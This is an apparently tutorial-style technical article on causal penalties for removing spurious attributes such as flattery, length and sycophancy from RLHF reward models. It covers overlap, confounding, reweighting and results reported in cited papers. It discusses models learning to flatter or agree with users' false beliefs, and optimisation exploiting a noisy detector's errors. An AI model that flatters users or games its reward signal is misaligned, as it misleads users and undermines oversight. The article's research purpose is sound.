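# Overlap, hidden confounding and measurement error in causal debiasing of reward models

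## What a causal penalty does to a reward model and what it assumes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Faults in the score therefore lead to faults in the language model's responses. One common fault is that the score rises with a surface attribute of the response, such as flattery, length or list formatting, even when the quality of the content does not change. This is usually called a spurious attribute.

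A causal penalty is an extra term in the training loss that corrects for one named attribute, such as flattery. The penalty grows when flattering and plain responses have different distributions of scores. It is called "causal" because the goal is a score that would stay the same if only the tone of a response changed. The method is easy to add to an existing pipeline because it needs no new preference data, only a record of the attribute for each response. It also assumes that the training data meet certain conditions, and a reward model can train smoothly to a low loss even when they don't.

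### How a surface attribute enters the score

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. For a prompt $x$, an annotator reads two responses and marks one as better; call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. Most reward models link scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

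Here $r$ is the score. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to this loss. The contribution falls to 0.13 if the winner leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted choices.

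The loss contains no information about why the winner won. If a feature is more common among winners than among the losers they beat, a score that rises with the feature will lower the loss, whatever the reason for the pattern. An invented example makes this concrete. Take 10,000 responses, each either good or bad in content and either flattering or plain in tone:

| | Flattering | Plain | Total |
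|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Bad | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Later calculations use these counts. Each of the four combinations of quality and tone is called a cell. Among flattering responses, 95% are good, compared with 20% of plain ones.

Suppose each pair contains a random good response and a random bad one, and annotators always choose the good one. Of the 5,000 pairs, about 3,648 then have a flattering winner and a plain loser, and only 48 have the reverse. In the remaining 1,304, both responses have the same tone. A reward model with access only to tone would minimise its loss by giving flattering responses a bonus of $\ln(3648/48) = \ln 76$, or about 4.3 points. It would order 3,648 pairs correctly and 48 wrongly, with ties in the rest. The bonus arises because flattery and good content go together in these data, even though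 no annotator in the example likes flattery.

A real reward model sees the content of a response as well as its tone, but tone can still affect the score. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation. A predictor that ignores the shortcut could in principle do as well on the training distribution, but training favors the shortcut because it is easier to represent. Tone can be such a shortcut because, for example, a compliment in the first sentence is easier to detect than a mistake in the fourth step of a proof.

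Annotators may also like the attribute for its own sake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this preference affects the score when the attribute is agreement with a user's false belief. Only mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, can create a difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, the average score favours agreement exactly when the log-odds of agreement winning, averaged over mixed pairs, are positive. Agreement can win most mixed pairs and still have the lower average score, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

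They then measured the gap on public reward models, using factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. In their formula for weak optimisation, the change in the rate of agreement is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the score gap, where $p$ is the rate before optimisation. The change is therefore small if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with.

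The pattern in the data need not be strong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five attributes, and collected judgements on the results. On average, the exaggerated attribute had a correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model. But the results varied considerably. Reward models and people mostly agreed about list formatting, and they chose the sycophantic rewrite at similar rates. Before adding a penalty, one should therefore measure whether the reward model overvalues the attribute in question.

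A planted attribute gives cleaner evidence, since nobody can argue that it makes a response better. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred and 20% of the rejected responses in a dialogue dataset. In the test pairs, 30% of the preferred and 30% of the rejected responses had the phrase. A standard reward model picked the preferred response in 59.2% of these pairs, compared with 70.6% when neither the training nor the test data contained the phrase.

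### The property behind the penalty

Write $T$ for a prompt together with its response, $Z$ for the spurious attribute, and $T(z)$ for the version of the text that would have existed if the attribute had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed fixed. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if its output is the same for every such version. For a reward model this means

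$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Take the compliments out of a response, leave every claim and every argument in place, and the score should not move.

Nobody can read this property off a dataset, because a dataset contains only one version of each response. All causal inference faces the same obstacle, since a patient, for example, either takes the drug or does not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data in these terms: the prompt and its two responses are the treatment, the annotator's choice is the outcome, and the choice the annotator would have made on another pair is unobserved. Writing the missing versions is difficult. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the source of the best-known causal penalty for reward models, gives the example of a response of length 100 that needs a counterfactual of length 50, and it is often impossible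 to halve a text while keeping its content.

So these methods enforce a consequence of invariance that ordinary data do reveal. Divide the text, conceptually, into what the attribute influences and what it does not, and call the second part $T^{\perp}$. Veitch and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an invariant score is a function of $T^{\perp}$ alone. If $T^{\perp}$ is statistically independent of the attribute in the data, any function of it is independent too, and an invariant score must satisfy

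$$r(T) \perp Z.$$

In other cases, the independence holds only given the preference label $L$ (preferred or rejected), and the condition becomes $r(T) \perp Z \mid L$. Both conditions concern scores and attribute values that a developer already has, so a training procedure can estimate how far a model is from satisfying either one.

Independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to technical answers that flatter and casual answers that do not, and 0 to all others. If half the responses of each tone are technical, flattering and plain responses each score 1 half the time. The two distributions are identical, yet changing the tone of any response would change its score. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independences bounds how often the output would stay the same if the attribute changed,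 so adding more conditions of this kind cannot narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues accept that theirs is "merely a necessary condition", but hope that ruling out models that violate it will guide training towards an invariant one.

### The training objective

Wang and colleagues sort responses into $M$ bins by the value of the attribute and train the reward model on

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

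The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss from above. The second is a sum over pairs of bins, where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores among the responses in bin $m$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much keeping these distributions alike counts relative to fitting the annotators' choices. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective is that of an ordinary reward model.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It averages each function in a large family under both distributions and takes the largest difference between the two averages, so it responds to differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. With a suitable family, defined by what is called a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, as the survey *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) explains.

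A yes-or-no attribute such as flattery needs two bins. For length, Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins, and 30 bins give 435 pairs to compare. They also varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100, and the reward models ranked shorter responses higher as it rose. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shrinking length bias, which is reasonable, although the ranking alone does not distinguish a bias that has reached zero from one that has changed sign.

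The penalty is estimated from a finite sample, and a flexible model can overfit it. Makar and colleagues, who use the same discrepancy on image and medical classifiers, warn that the penalty can be lower on the training data than its true value. They therefore recompute it on held-out data and discard any model for which it differs significantly from zero.

The preference loss also depends only on score differences within a prompt, whereas the penalty pools scores across prompts. A reward model could therefore lower all its scores on prompts that tend to attract flattery and raise them on prompts that do not. This could reduce the penalty without changing the preference loss or removing the flattery bonus within mixed pairs.

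### The marginal and the conditional penalty

The penalty in the formula above is the marginal one. It compares the scores of flattering and plain responses over the whole dataset. The conditional penalty makes the comparison twice, once among preferred responses and once among rejected ones, and adds the results. Veitch and colleagues introduced both. With a binary attribute they are

$$\text{marginal} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid Z{=}0),\, P(r \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

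$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{l \in \{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid Z{=}0, L{=}l),\, P(r \mid Z{=}1, L{=}l)\big)$$

In the example, an ideal reward model gives every good response 1 and every bad response 0, regardless of tone. Its scores average 0.95 for flattering responses and 0.20 for plain ones, because a much larger share of the flattering ones are good. The marginal penalty is therefore well above zero even though the model has no bias. If the model adds an amount $b$ to the score of every flattering response, the difference in averages becomes $0.75 + b$. This is zero only at $b = -0.75$, which means the model must deduct 0.75 points from every flattering response for its tone.

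Even then the full distributions do not match. They cannot match for any score that puts all good responses above some threshold and all bad ones below it, since 95% of one group and 20% of the other would lie above the threshold. A strong enough marginal penalty on these data must therefore reduce the model's ability to separate good responses from bad. The conditional penalty compares good responses with good ones and bad with bad, so the difference is $b$ and the ideal model incurs no penalty.

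A theorem of Veitch and colleagues shows that whether the conditional or the marginal penalty fits depends on how the attribute and the label came to be associated. Wang and colleagues tried both but did not choose between them on causal grounds, and neither did better throughout. The conditional penalty removed more of a planted flattering phrase. But the marginal penalty did better in a test of whether age, gender and race sway yes-or-no decisions about people, where the average effect was 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for an ordinary reward model.

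Wang and colleagues' sentiment experiments show that reducing measured bias can also reduce accuracy. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which positive reviews were tied to a concept such as music or comedy. The conditional penalty reduced measured bias the most, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept averaged about 58%, which is poor for a choice between two labels. The ordinary reward model averaged 74% on these reviews, and the marginal penalty 88%. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty gave accuracies above 97%, so the loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work.

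Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on their planted phrase. It raised accuracy from 59.2% to 67.1% on test data like the training data, and from 53.9% to 57.9% on other datasets. Their own method, which splits the model's internal representation into a part that feeds the score and a part that does not, reached 70.6% and 61.2%. Their comparison may favour the method they developed, but the penalty clearly beat no penalty. Their more basic objection is that someone must name the attribute in advance, so a penalty on flattery does not protect against a bias towards jargon.

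### What has to be true of the data

The first condition is overlap: every cell must contain responses. With $Q$ for quality,

$$P(Q = q,\, Z = z) > 0 \quad \text{for every } q \text{ and } z.$$

Makar and colleagues write overlap as $P(Z)P(Q) \ll P(Z,Q)$, which means that any combination that would occur if quality and attribute were unrelated must also occur in the data. The example satisfies this, though its smallest cell, bad and flattering, holds only 2% of the responses. If those 200 responses were missing, the conditional penalty would have no flattering responses to compare among the rejected ones, and the data would contain no example of a flattering response that is bad. Accuracy can fall well before a cell is empty. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to varying degrees, then tested them on pairs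 where the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 64.5% when the training correlation was zero and 57.8% when it was 0.9.

Hidden common causes are the next concern. The argument for the penalty assumed that the part of the text which the attribute does not influence is independent of the attribute, either outright or once the label is fixed:

$$T^{\perp} \perp Z \ \ \text{(marginal penalty)}, \qquad T^{\perp} \perp Z \mid L \ \ \text{(conditional penalty)}.$$

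An unrecorded factor that shapes both the attribute and the content can violate this assumption. The penalty then penalises legitimate differences in content, because even an invariant score would fail the independence test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers. If nobody records who the experts are, a penalty on jargon may also lower the scores of the specialised content that comes with it. Some hidden common causes do no harm, and which ones are harmful depends on which of the two penalties is used.

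Finally, the attribute must be measured accurately. Training never has access to $Z$ itself, only to a proxy $\tilde{Z}$, such as the output of a tone classifier or a count of bullet points, and the assumption is that

$$\tilde{Z} = Z.$$

The penalty evens out scores across values of the proxy, but scores can still vary with the real attribute wherever the proxy is wrong. A text search finds a planted phrase every time, but proxies for naturally occurring attributes are less accurate. Wang and colleagues used keywords to find responses that touch on age, and their list for middle age includes "mature" and "sophisticated", which can also describe things unrelated to age. Agreement with a user is even harder to detect, because people often imply a stance without stating it. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector of agreement to be noisy, and they warn that optimisation against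 such a detector may exploit its systematic errors.

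## Checking that good and bad responses exist at every level of the attribute

Overlap is the easiest of the three conditions to check, because most of the work is counting. It comes down to the formula from Makar and colleagues:

$$P(Q)\,P(Z) \ll P(Q, Z).$$

The symbol $\ll$ stands for absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under the distribution on the right also has probability zero under the one on the left. If tone were unrelated to quality in the running example, 20% of all responses would be bad and flattering. The actual share is 2%, but the condition still holds because it only requires the share to be above zero.

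When quality and the attribute each have only a few levels, the condition requires at least one response for every combination of the two. The exception is when no response in the data flatters. The condition then holds, but there is no flattery to penalise. Makar and colleagues need the condition because their method reweights the data until quality and the attribute are unrelated, and reweighting cannot fill a combination that has no responses.

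### Empty cells and thin cells

Suppose the 200 bad, flattering responses were missing from the example, and consider two reward models. One gives every good response 1 and every bad response 0. The other gives 1 to any response that is good or flattering, and 0 to the rest. Both models give the same score to every response in the data, so they have the same preference loss and the same value of any penalty that a developer could compute. They differ only on bad, flattering responses, which the second model scores as highly as good ones. More responses from the same source would not distinguish the models, since all of them would fall in the three cells where the scores match. In causal inference terms, the effect of flattery on bad responses is not identified.

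An extra assumption can make up for the lack of bad flattering responses. We can write the score as $r = aQ + bZ + cQZ$, with $Q = 1$ for good and $Z = 1$ for flattering. Comparing good plain responses with bad plain ones gives $a$, and comparing good flattering responses with good plain ones gives $b + c$, but the data can't determine $b$ alone. If flattery adds the same amount to good and bad responses, then $c = 0$ and the second comparison gives $b$. A neural network doesn't have to satisfy this assumption. In the second model above, $b = 1$ and $c = -1$, so flattery adds nothing to the score of a good response and one point to the score of a bad one.

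In a thin cell, the effect is still identified, but the estimate is noisy. Training makes this worse because it computes the penalty on small batches. A batch of 64 pairs from the example contains 64 bad responses, of which 2.6 on average are flattering, too few to estimate the distribution of their scores well. About 7% of batches contain no flattering bad responses.

Makar and colleagues suspect that this is why the conditional penalty did poorly in their own experiments. In one, they trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays after removing many women without pneumonia from the training data, so that 90% of the women had the disease and 90% of the men did not. Their proportions imply that women without pneumonia made up 2.5% of the training data, about the same share as the bad and flattering cell. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks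 a random sick patient above a random healthy one. On test data where sex no longer predicted pneumonia, the classifier trained with the conditional penalty scored 0.71, and the one trained with their weighted marginal penalty scored 0.75. On test data like the training data, the scores were 0.73 and 0.85. Both penalties fit the causal structure they assumed, so unstable estimates are a reasonable explanation.

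### How to count

Counting good and bad responses at each level of the attribute requires a measure of quality that the attribute does not influence. The preference label, the obvious candidate, is often a poor measure. For example, annotators in the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined favoured list formatting. If this is partly a matter of taste, some bad responses with lists were preferred, and the label wrongly counts them as good. The label is also relative, because a rejected response may be good but have lost to a better one. Many flattering responses can therefore be rejected even if no flattering response is bad.

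Better measures include whether a maths answer matches the known one, whether code passes its tests, and how a rater judges a response's claims against a reference answer once formatting and pleasantries are removed. A second table that uses the preference label is still useful, because the conditional penalty compares scores within that table's cells.

Measurement errors tend to make empty cells look filled. Suppose that no flattering response is bad, but the quality measure is wrong 5% of the time. It will then label 190 of the 3,800 good, flattering responses as bad, and the empty cell will look almost the same as one that really contains 200. Error rates of this size are normal for automatic labels. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT record whether reviews mentioned concepts such as food or service. They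 ran every annotation twice and kept only the consistent results. Accuracy was 90.4% on the one concept they checked against human labels. So a developer should read a sample from every thin cell before trusting it.

A continuous attribute such as length must be divided into bins. Narrow bins can be empty by chance, while wide ones can hide gaps. For example, a bin for 200 to 600 words may contain both good and bad answers, but with the good ones all near 600 words and the bad ones all near 200. Repeating the count with several bin widths is an easy precaution. The number of bins also grows quickly when an attribute has several parts. Wang and colleagues crossed four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups in their test of demographic bias, which gave 60 bins. They had 35,567 examples, so the average bin held fewer than 600 before any division into preferred and rejected, and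 rarely mentioned combinations probably had far fewer.

Then the table has to be split by prompt type. Here is one way the 10,000 responses in the example could divide:

| | Good, flattering | Good, plain | Bad, flattering | Bad, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths prompts | 1,500 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Advice prompts | 2,300 | 700 | 200 | 2,800 |
| All prompts | 3,800 | 1,200 | 200 | 4,800 |

The pooled row has no empty cell, but the maths row does. Because a reward model can easily distinguish a maths prompt from a request for advice, it could learn that a compliment indicates a correct proof, and no maths response in the data would contradict this.

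Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give reasons to expect such gaps. For example, professional questions tend to attract formal replies, so informal ones are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also argue that the effect of an attribute can depend on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. Treating every prompt as its own type would leave nearly all cells empty, so it makes sense to split prompts only where the attribute's frequency or its relationship to quality is likely to differ.

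Finally, the preference loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so a developer should count the pairs whose responses differ on the attribute. If good and bad responses are paired at random within each prompt type, only about 47 pairs in the example have a plain winner and a flattering loser, all of them on advice prompts. These pairs are the only direct evidence in the preference loss that a flattering response can lose to a plain one. Some datasets may have no such pairs. If both responses to each prompt were written under the same instruction about tone, no pair would differ in tone, even if every cell were full.

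### Why overlap seems to fail for any text

Whether a response is flattering depends entirely on its words. Given the full text, the probability that it flatters is either 0 or 1, so overlap seems impossible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar run into the same difficulty with preference data. Taken literally, overlap requires every possible prompt and pair of responses to have a positive probability of appearing, and no dataset comes close to covering the space of possible texts.

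In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study a version of this problem where the question is, for example, whether a polite email gets a faster reply. The analyst has to adjust for features such as topic, which may be correlated with politeness and also affect the reply. But adjusting for the whole text would require comparing polite and rude emails with identical wording, which don't exist.

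Their answer is to adjust only for the part of the text that matters to the outcome apart from the attribute itself. They divide the text, in theory, into a part that only politeness shapes, a part that only other properties shape, and a part that both shape together. The part that only politeness shapes is not needed for the adjustment, so they discard it. If $W$ stands for what remains, overlap becomes

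$$0 < P(Z = 1 \mid W) < 1.$$

Nobody observes $W$ directly. Gui and Veitch replace it with two predictions for each text $T$, namely the expected outcome $Y$ with and without the attribute:

$$\eta(T) = \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 0, T],\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 1, T]\big).$$

Two emails with the same pair of predictions count as comparable, even if their wording differs. This works if the text contains all the common causes of the attribute and the outcome in the assumed causal structure, overlap holds for $W$, and readers perceive the attribute as the writer intended it. Overlap is therefore still an assumption, but about the content of the text rather than its exact words.

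The method's average error was at most 0.11 on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was known. An estimator that used only the outcome predictions had an average error of up to 0.56. However, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57 to 87% of runs, so they were too narrow.

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proves that overlap holds whenever the attribute is separable from the confounding features, meaning that those features never fix its value. This condition nearly restates overlap, but it suggests asking whether a writer could have changed the attribute and kept everything else that matters. This is nearly always possible for flattery but sometimes impossible for length, because a complete proof of a difficult theorem does not fit into twenty words. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise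 give completeness and conciseness as features that rarely occur together. More data can fill a cell that is empty because nobody happened to write such a response, but not one that is empty because nobody could.

Discarding the right part of the text is also hard in practice. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, point out that the numerical representation a network learns from a text tends to encode the attribute again. They prove that if $R$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in predicting the attribute from the representation, then the share of texts for which the probability of the attribute lies between $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ is at most $R/\alpha$. For example, if a classifier can recover the tone with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of texts can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

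Gui and Veitch's method left only 2 to 6% of test texts in that range in their simulations with Amazon reviews of health products, where the attribute was positive or negative wording. With a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding, two versions of the method had biases of 0.17 and 0.19, worse than the 0.15 from an unadjusted comparison. The problem was less severe on real consumer complaints with hedging as the attribute, where 71% of texts were in that range.

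Neubrander and colleagues propose hiding the words that define the attribute while the network trains. This raised the share of texts in the range to between 87 and 98% and reduced the bias from 0.15 to 0.03. Their training loss also contains a term that pushes the estimated probabilities into the range, so the high share is weak evidence that overlap holds. The lower bias is more convincing. In a simulation with topic models, they also erased everything linearly predictive of the attribute. This left hardly any extreme probabilities, but the estimate was exactly as biased as one with no adjustment, because the erased information included the confounders.

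A developer can use this idea to supplement the cell counts by masking the compliments in each response, training a classifier to predict flattery from the remaining text, and looking for groups of responses where the prediction is almost certain. Within those groups, responses with similar content almost always have the same tone. This method can find such groups even if the table has no row for them.

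### What correlation between features costs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the literal overlap requirement with one they call latent positivity. They assume that a limited set of features determines the reward, so overlap has to hold only for combinations of those features across the prompt and both responses. If it does, a reward model can predict the preference between two unseen texts from other texts with the same features. However, someone, or the network itself, has to find the features, and leaving out one that matters biases the result.

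Their experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following shows the effect of weak latent overlap. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has a score from 0 to 5 for each feature. They replaced the original preferences with ones computed from a known formula, a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, which differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. The reward models were small networks on top of fixed text representations from Llama-3-8B, and had no access to the two scores.

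Each reward model was tested on two sets of pairs. The first contained new pairs with the same correlation as the training data. The second contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

| Training correlation | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
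| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy falls by 6.7 points on the reversed pairs but hardly changes on familiar data, so an ordinary held-out test set would not reveal the drop. The reversed pairs are harder in any case, since even the model trained on uncorrelated features scores 4.8 points lower on them than on familiar data. Only the widening of this gap, from 4.8 to 9.8 points, is due to the correlation.

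The reason lies in how few pairs are informative. When one response is better on both features, it wins whatever the weights are, so the pair reveals nothing about their relative importance. If the scores follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs in which the features disagree is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}.$$

The share of pairs from which the model can learn how to weigh the two features falls from 50% at a correlation of 0 to 14% at 0.9. Out of 15,000 pairs, that is a drop from 7,500 to about 2,150.

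The correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the row for 0.6 is close to what a developer would get without any selection. Both features were real causes of the preference in this experiment, but the same arithmetic applies to a spurious attribute that correlates with quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that no combination was entirely missing, so enough data would eventually have solved the problem. In their separate case study of labellers with different aims, some combinations were entirely missing, and no model reached 55% on those.

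### An experiment with an empty cell

In their sentiment experiments, Wang and colleagues test the causal penalty on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon's shoe department that deliberately lack one combination of sentiment and concept. It is unclear which combination they removed. They write that all positive reviews were linked to one concept, such as food on Yelp, which would leave no positive reviews that don't mention food. But they also say they followed Zhou and colleagues, who, among reviews that mentioned a concept, kept only those with the more common sentiment. That leaves no negative reviews that mention food, and no positive reviews that mention service on Yelp or size on Amazon, because negative reviews were more common for those two concepts.

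The results suggest that Zhou and colleagues' version is more likely, but the evidence is thin. If all positive reviews mentioned the concept, an ordinary reward model should lean towards "positive" whenever the concept appears, and it did so for five of the nine concepts. Zhou and colleagues' procedure predicts a lean towards "negative" for service and size, and both occurred, which brings its matches to seven of nine. Acting and style fit neither account.

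The usual table of correctness by concept would not have shown the gap on either reading. Wang and colleagues put the review in the prompt and used the labels "positive" and "negative" as the two responses. Both responses in a pair therefore share the concept, and exactly one of them is correct, so the table has no empty cell. The gap appears only after a further split by the sentiment of the review, as in the flattery example, where the split was by prompt type.

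This also limits what a penalty can do. Suppose that no negative review mentions food. A model that uses the shortcut of choosing "positive" whenever it detects food is then right on every food review in the training data. It can have the same scores as an ideal model on all the training data, and therefore the same marginal and conditional penalties. A penalty could still help indirectly, for instance if the shortcut makes the model more confident on food reviews and the penalty evens out its confidence across reviews.

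The table shows the average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, along with two training details. The review counts are from Zhou and colleagues' training sets before filtering.

| | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Marginal penalty | 97.7% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| Weight of conditional penalty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
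| Training reviews | 34,184 | 14,956 | 70,117 |

The conditional penalty may have done so well on Yelp and so badly on IMDB because its weight was three times as large on IMDB, and because IMDB was the smallest dataset. With batches of 64 and a single pass through the data, the IMDB model had at most 234 updates, compared with 534 for Yelp. The conditional penalty divides each batch by label as well as by concept, so a short, noisy training run should affect it most. The larger weight alone is a less convincing explanation, because the marginal penalty also had its largest weight on IMDB and accuracy rose there. But the two penalties' weights are not on the same scale, so this comparison does not rule out the larger weight as the cause.

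The low bias on IMDB is weak evidence that the conditional penalty works, because a model that guesses at random has a bias of zero. Zhou and colleagues introduced this measure of bias, which is the change in accuracy associated with the concept among positive reviews minus the same change among negative ones. On reviews that mentioned music, the conditional penalty reduced the bias from 13.5 to 2.9 points, but accuracy was 55.7%, and guessing gives 50% on the balanced test sets that Zhou and colleagues specify.

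The gains on Yelp are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, on their filtered data without any penalty. It correctly classified 94 to 98% of the Yelp reviews with the concept and 89 to 91% of those on IMDB. Wang and colleagues built an ordinary reward model on Llama-3 8B and used it to fine-tune the model they tested, which reached only about 70% on Yelp. An empty cell is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Something else probably went wrong in the longer training process, and the penalty may have helped with that instead of removing the shortcut.

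Zhou and colleagues' results also show that an empty cell does not always do much damage. On Yelp and IMDB, filtering changed DistilBERT's accuracy on reviews with the concept by less than three points. On a smaller set of restaurant reviews, accuracy for those that mentioned food fell from 74.1% to 58.1%. Because the training data has no examples of the missing combination, a model's behaviour on it depends on what the model learned elsewhere. In pretraining, a language model learns a good deal about how people complain about food, but the Yelp results do not show whether it learns as much about bad answers that flatter.

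## What to do when some combinations are rare or missing

When a combination is rare, a developer can give its few responses more weight, using only the counts. If a combination is missing entirely, the developer must either limit the claim to prompts where every combination has responses or obtain the missing responses by commissioning new ones or rewriting existing ones.

### Giving rare responses more weight

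Makar and colleagues give each training example the weight

$$u(q,z) = \frac{P(Q=q)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Q=q,\,Z=z)}.$$

The numerator is the share of the data that the cell would have if quality and tone were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In the running example, half of the responses are good and 40% are flattering, which gives these weights:

| | Responses | Weight | Weighted count |
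|---|---|---|---|
| Good, flattering | 3,800 | 0.53 | 2,000 |
| Good, plain | 1,200 | 2.5 | 3,000 |
| Bad, flattering | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Bad, plain | 4,800 | 0.625 | 3,000 |

After weighting, half of the responses in each tone group are good. A reward model that scores good responses 1 and bad ones 0 now averages 0.5 in both groups, so it incurs no marginal penalty. Without the weights, the marginal penalty pushed the same model to deduct 0.75 points for flattery.

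Makar and colleagues use the weights twice in their training objective:

$$\sum_i u_i\,\ell_i \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P^u_{0},\, P^u_{1}\big).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the prediction loss on example $i$, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $P^u_0$ and $P^u_1$ are the weighted distributions of the model's internal representation at the two levels of the attribute.

They trained classifiers on individually labelled examples. A reward model's preference loss compares two responses, so one way to extend the method is to multiply the two responses' weights. The 48 pairs with a plain winner and a flattering loser then get a weight of 25 each, and the 3,648 pairs with a flattering winner and a plain loser get 0.33 each. Both groups have a total weight of 1,200, so the best flattery bonus for a model with access only to tone falls from 4.3 points to zero. This works because the example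 pairs good and bad responses without regard to tone.

The price is precision. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted responses that would estimate an average about as precisely:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i u_i\big)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}.$$

By this measure, the 10,000 responses provide as much information as about 3,290 would. The 4,000 flattering responses provide only as much as about 760, because 200 of them account for half of their total weight. The 5,000 pairs provide as much as about 670.

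Weighting also magnifies labelling errors. With the 5% error rate from the previous section, half of the flattering responses labelled bad would actually be good. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective number of flattering responses from 760 to 1,490, but good responses then make up two thirds of the weighted flattering group, so part of the correlation between flattery and quality returns.

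Makar and colleagues argue that both the weights and the penalty are needed. A marginal penalty without weights biases the model whenever quality and the attribute are correlated. Weighting alone would remove the shortcut given unlimited data, but the estimates are noisy in a finite sample. The penalty reduces this noise by ruling out models that depend heavily on the attribute. For a linear model, it limits the coefficient along the direction from the average plain text to the average flattering text to at most $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $\tau$ is the largest discrepancy allowed and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance between the two averages. This limit does not exclude the best model, because the best predictor in the weighted data does not use the attribute.

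Their chest X-ray experiment supports the argument. The figures are AUROC averaged over five runs:

| | Sex no longer predicts pneumonia | Same correlation as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

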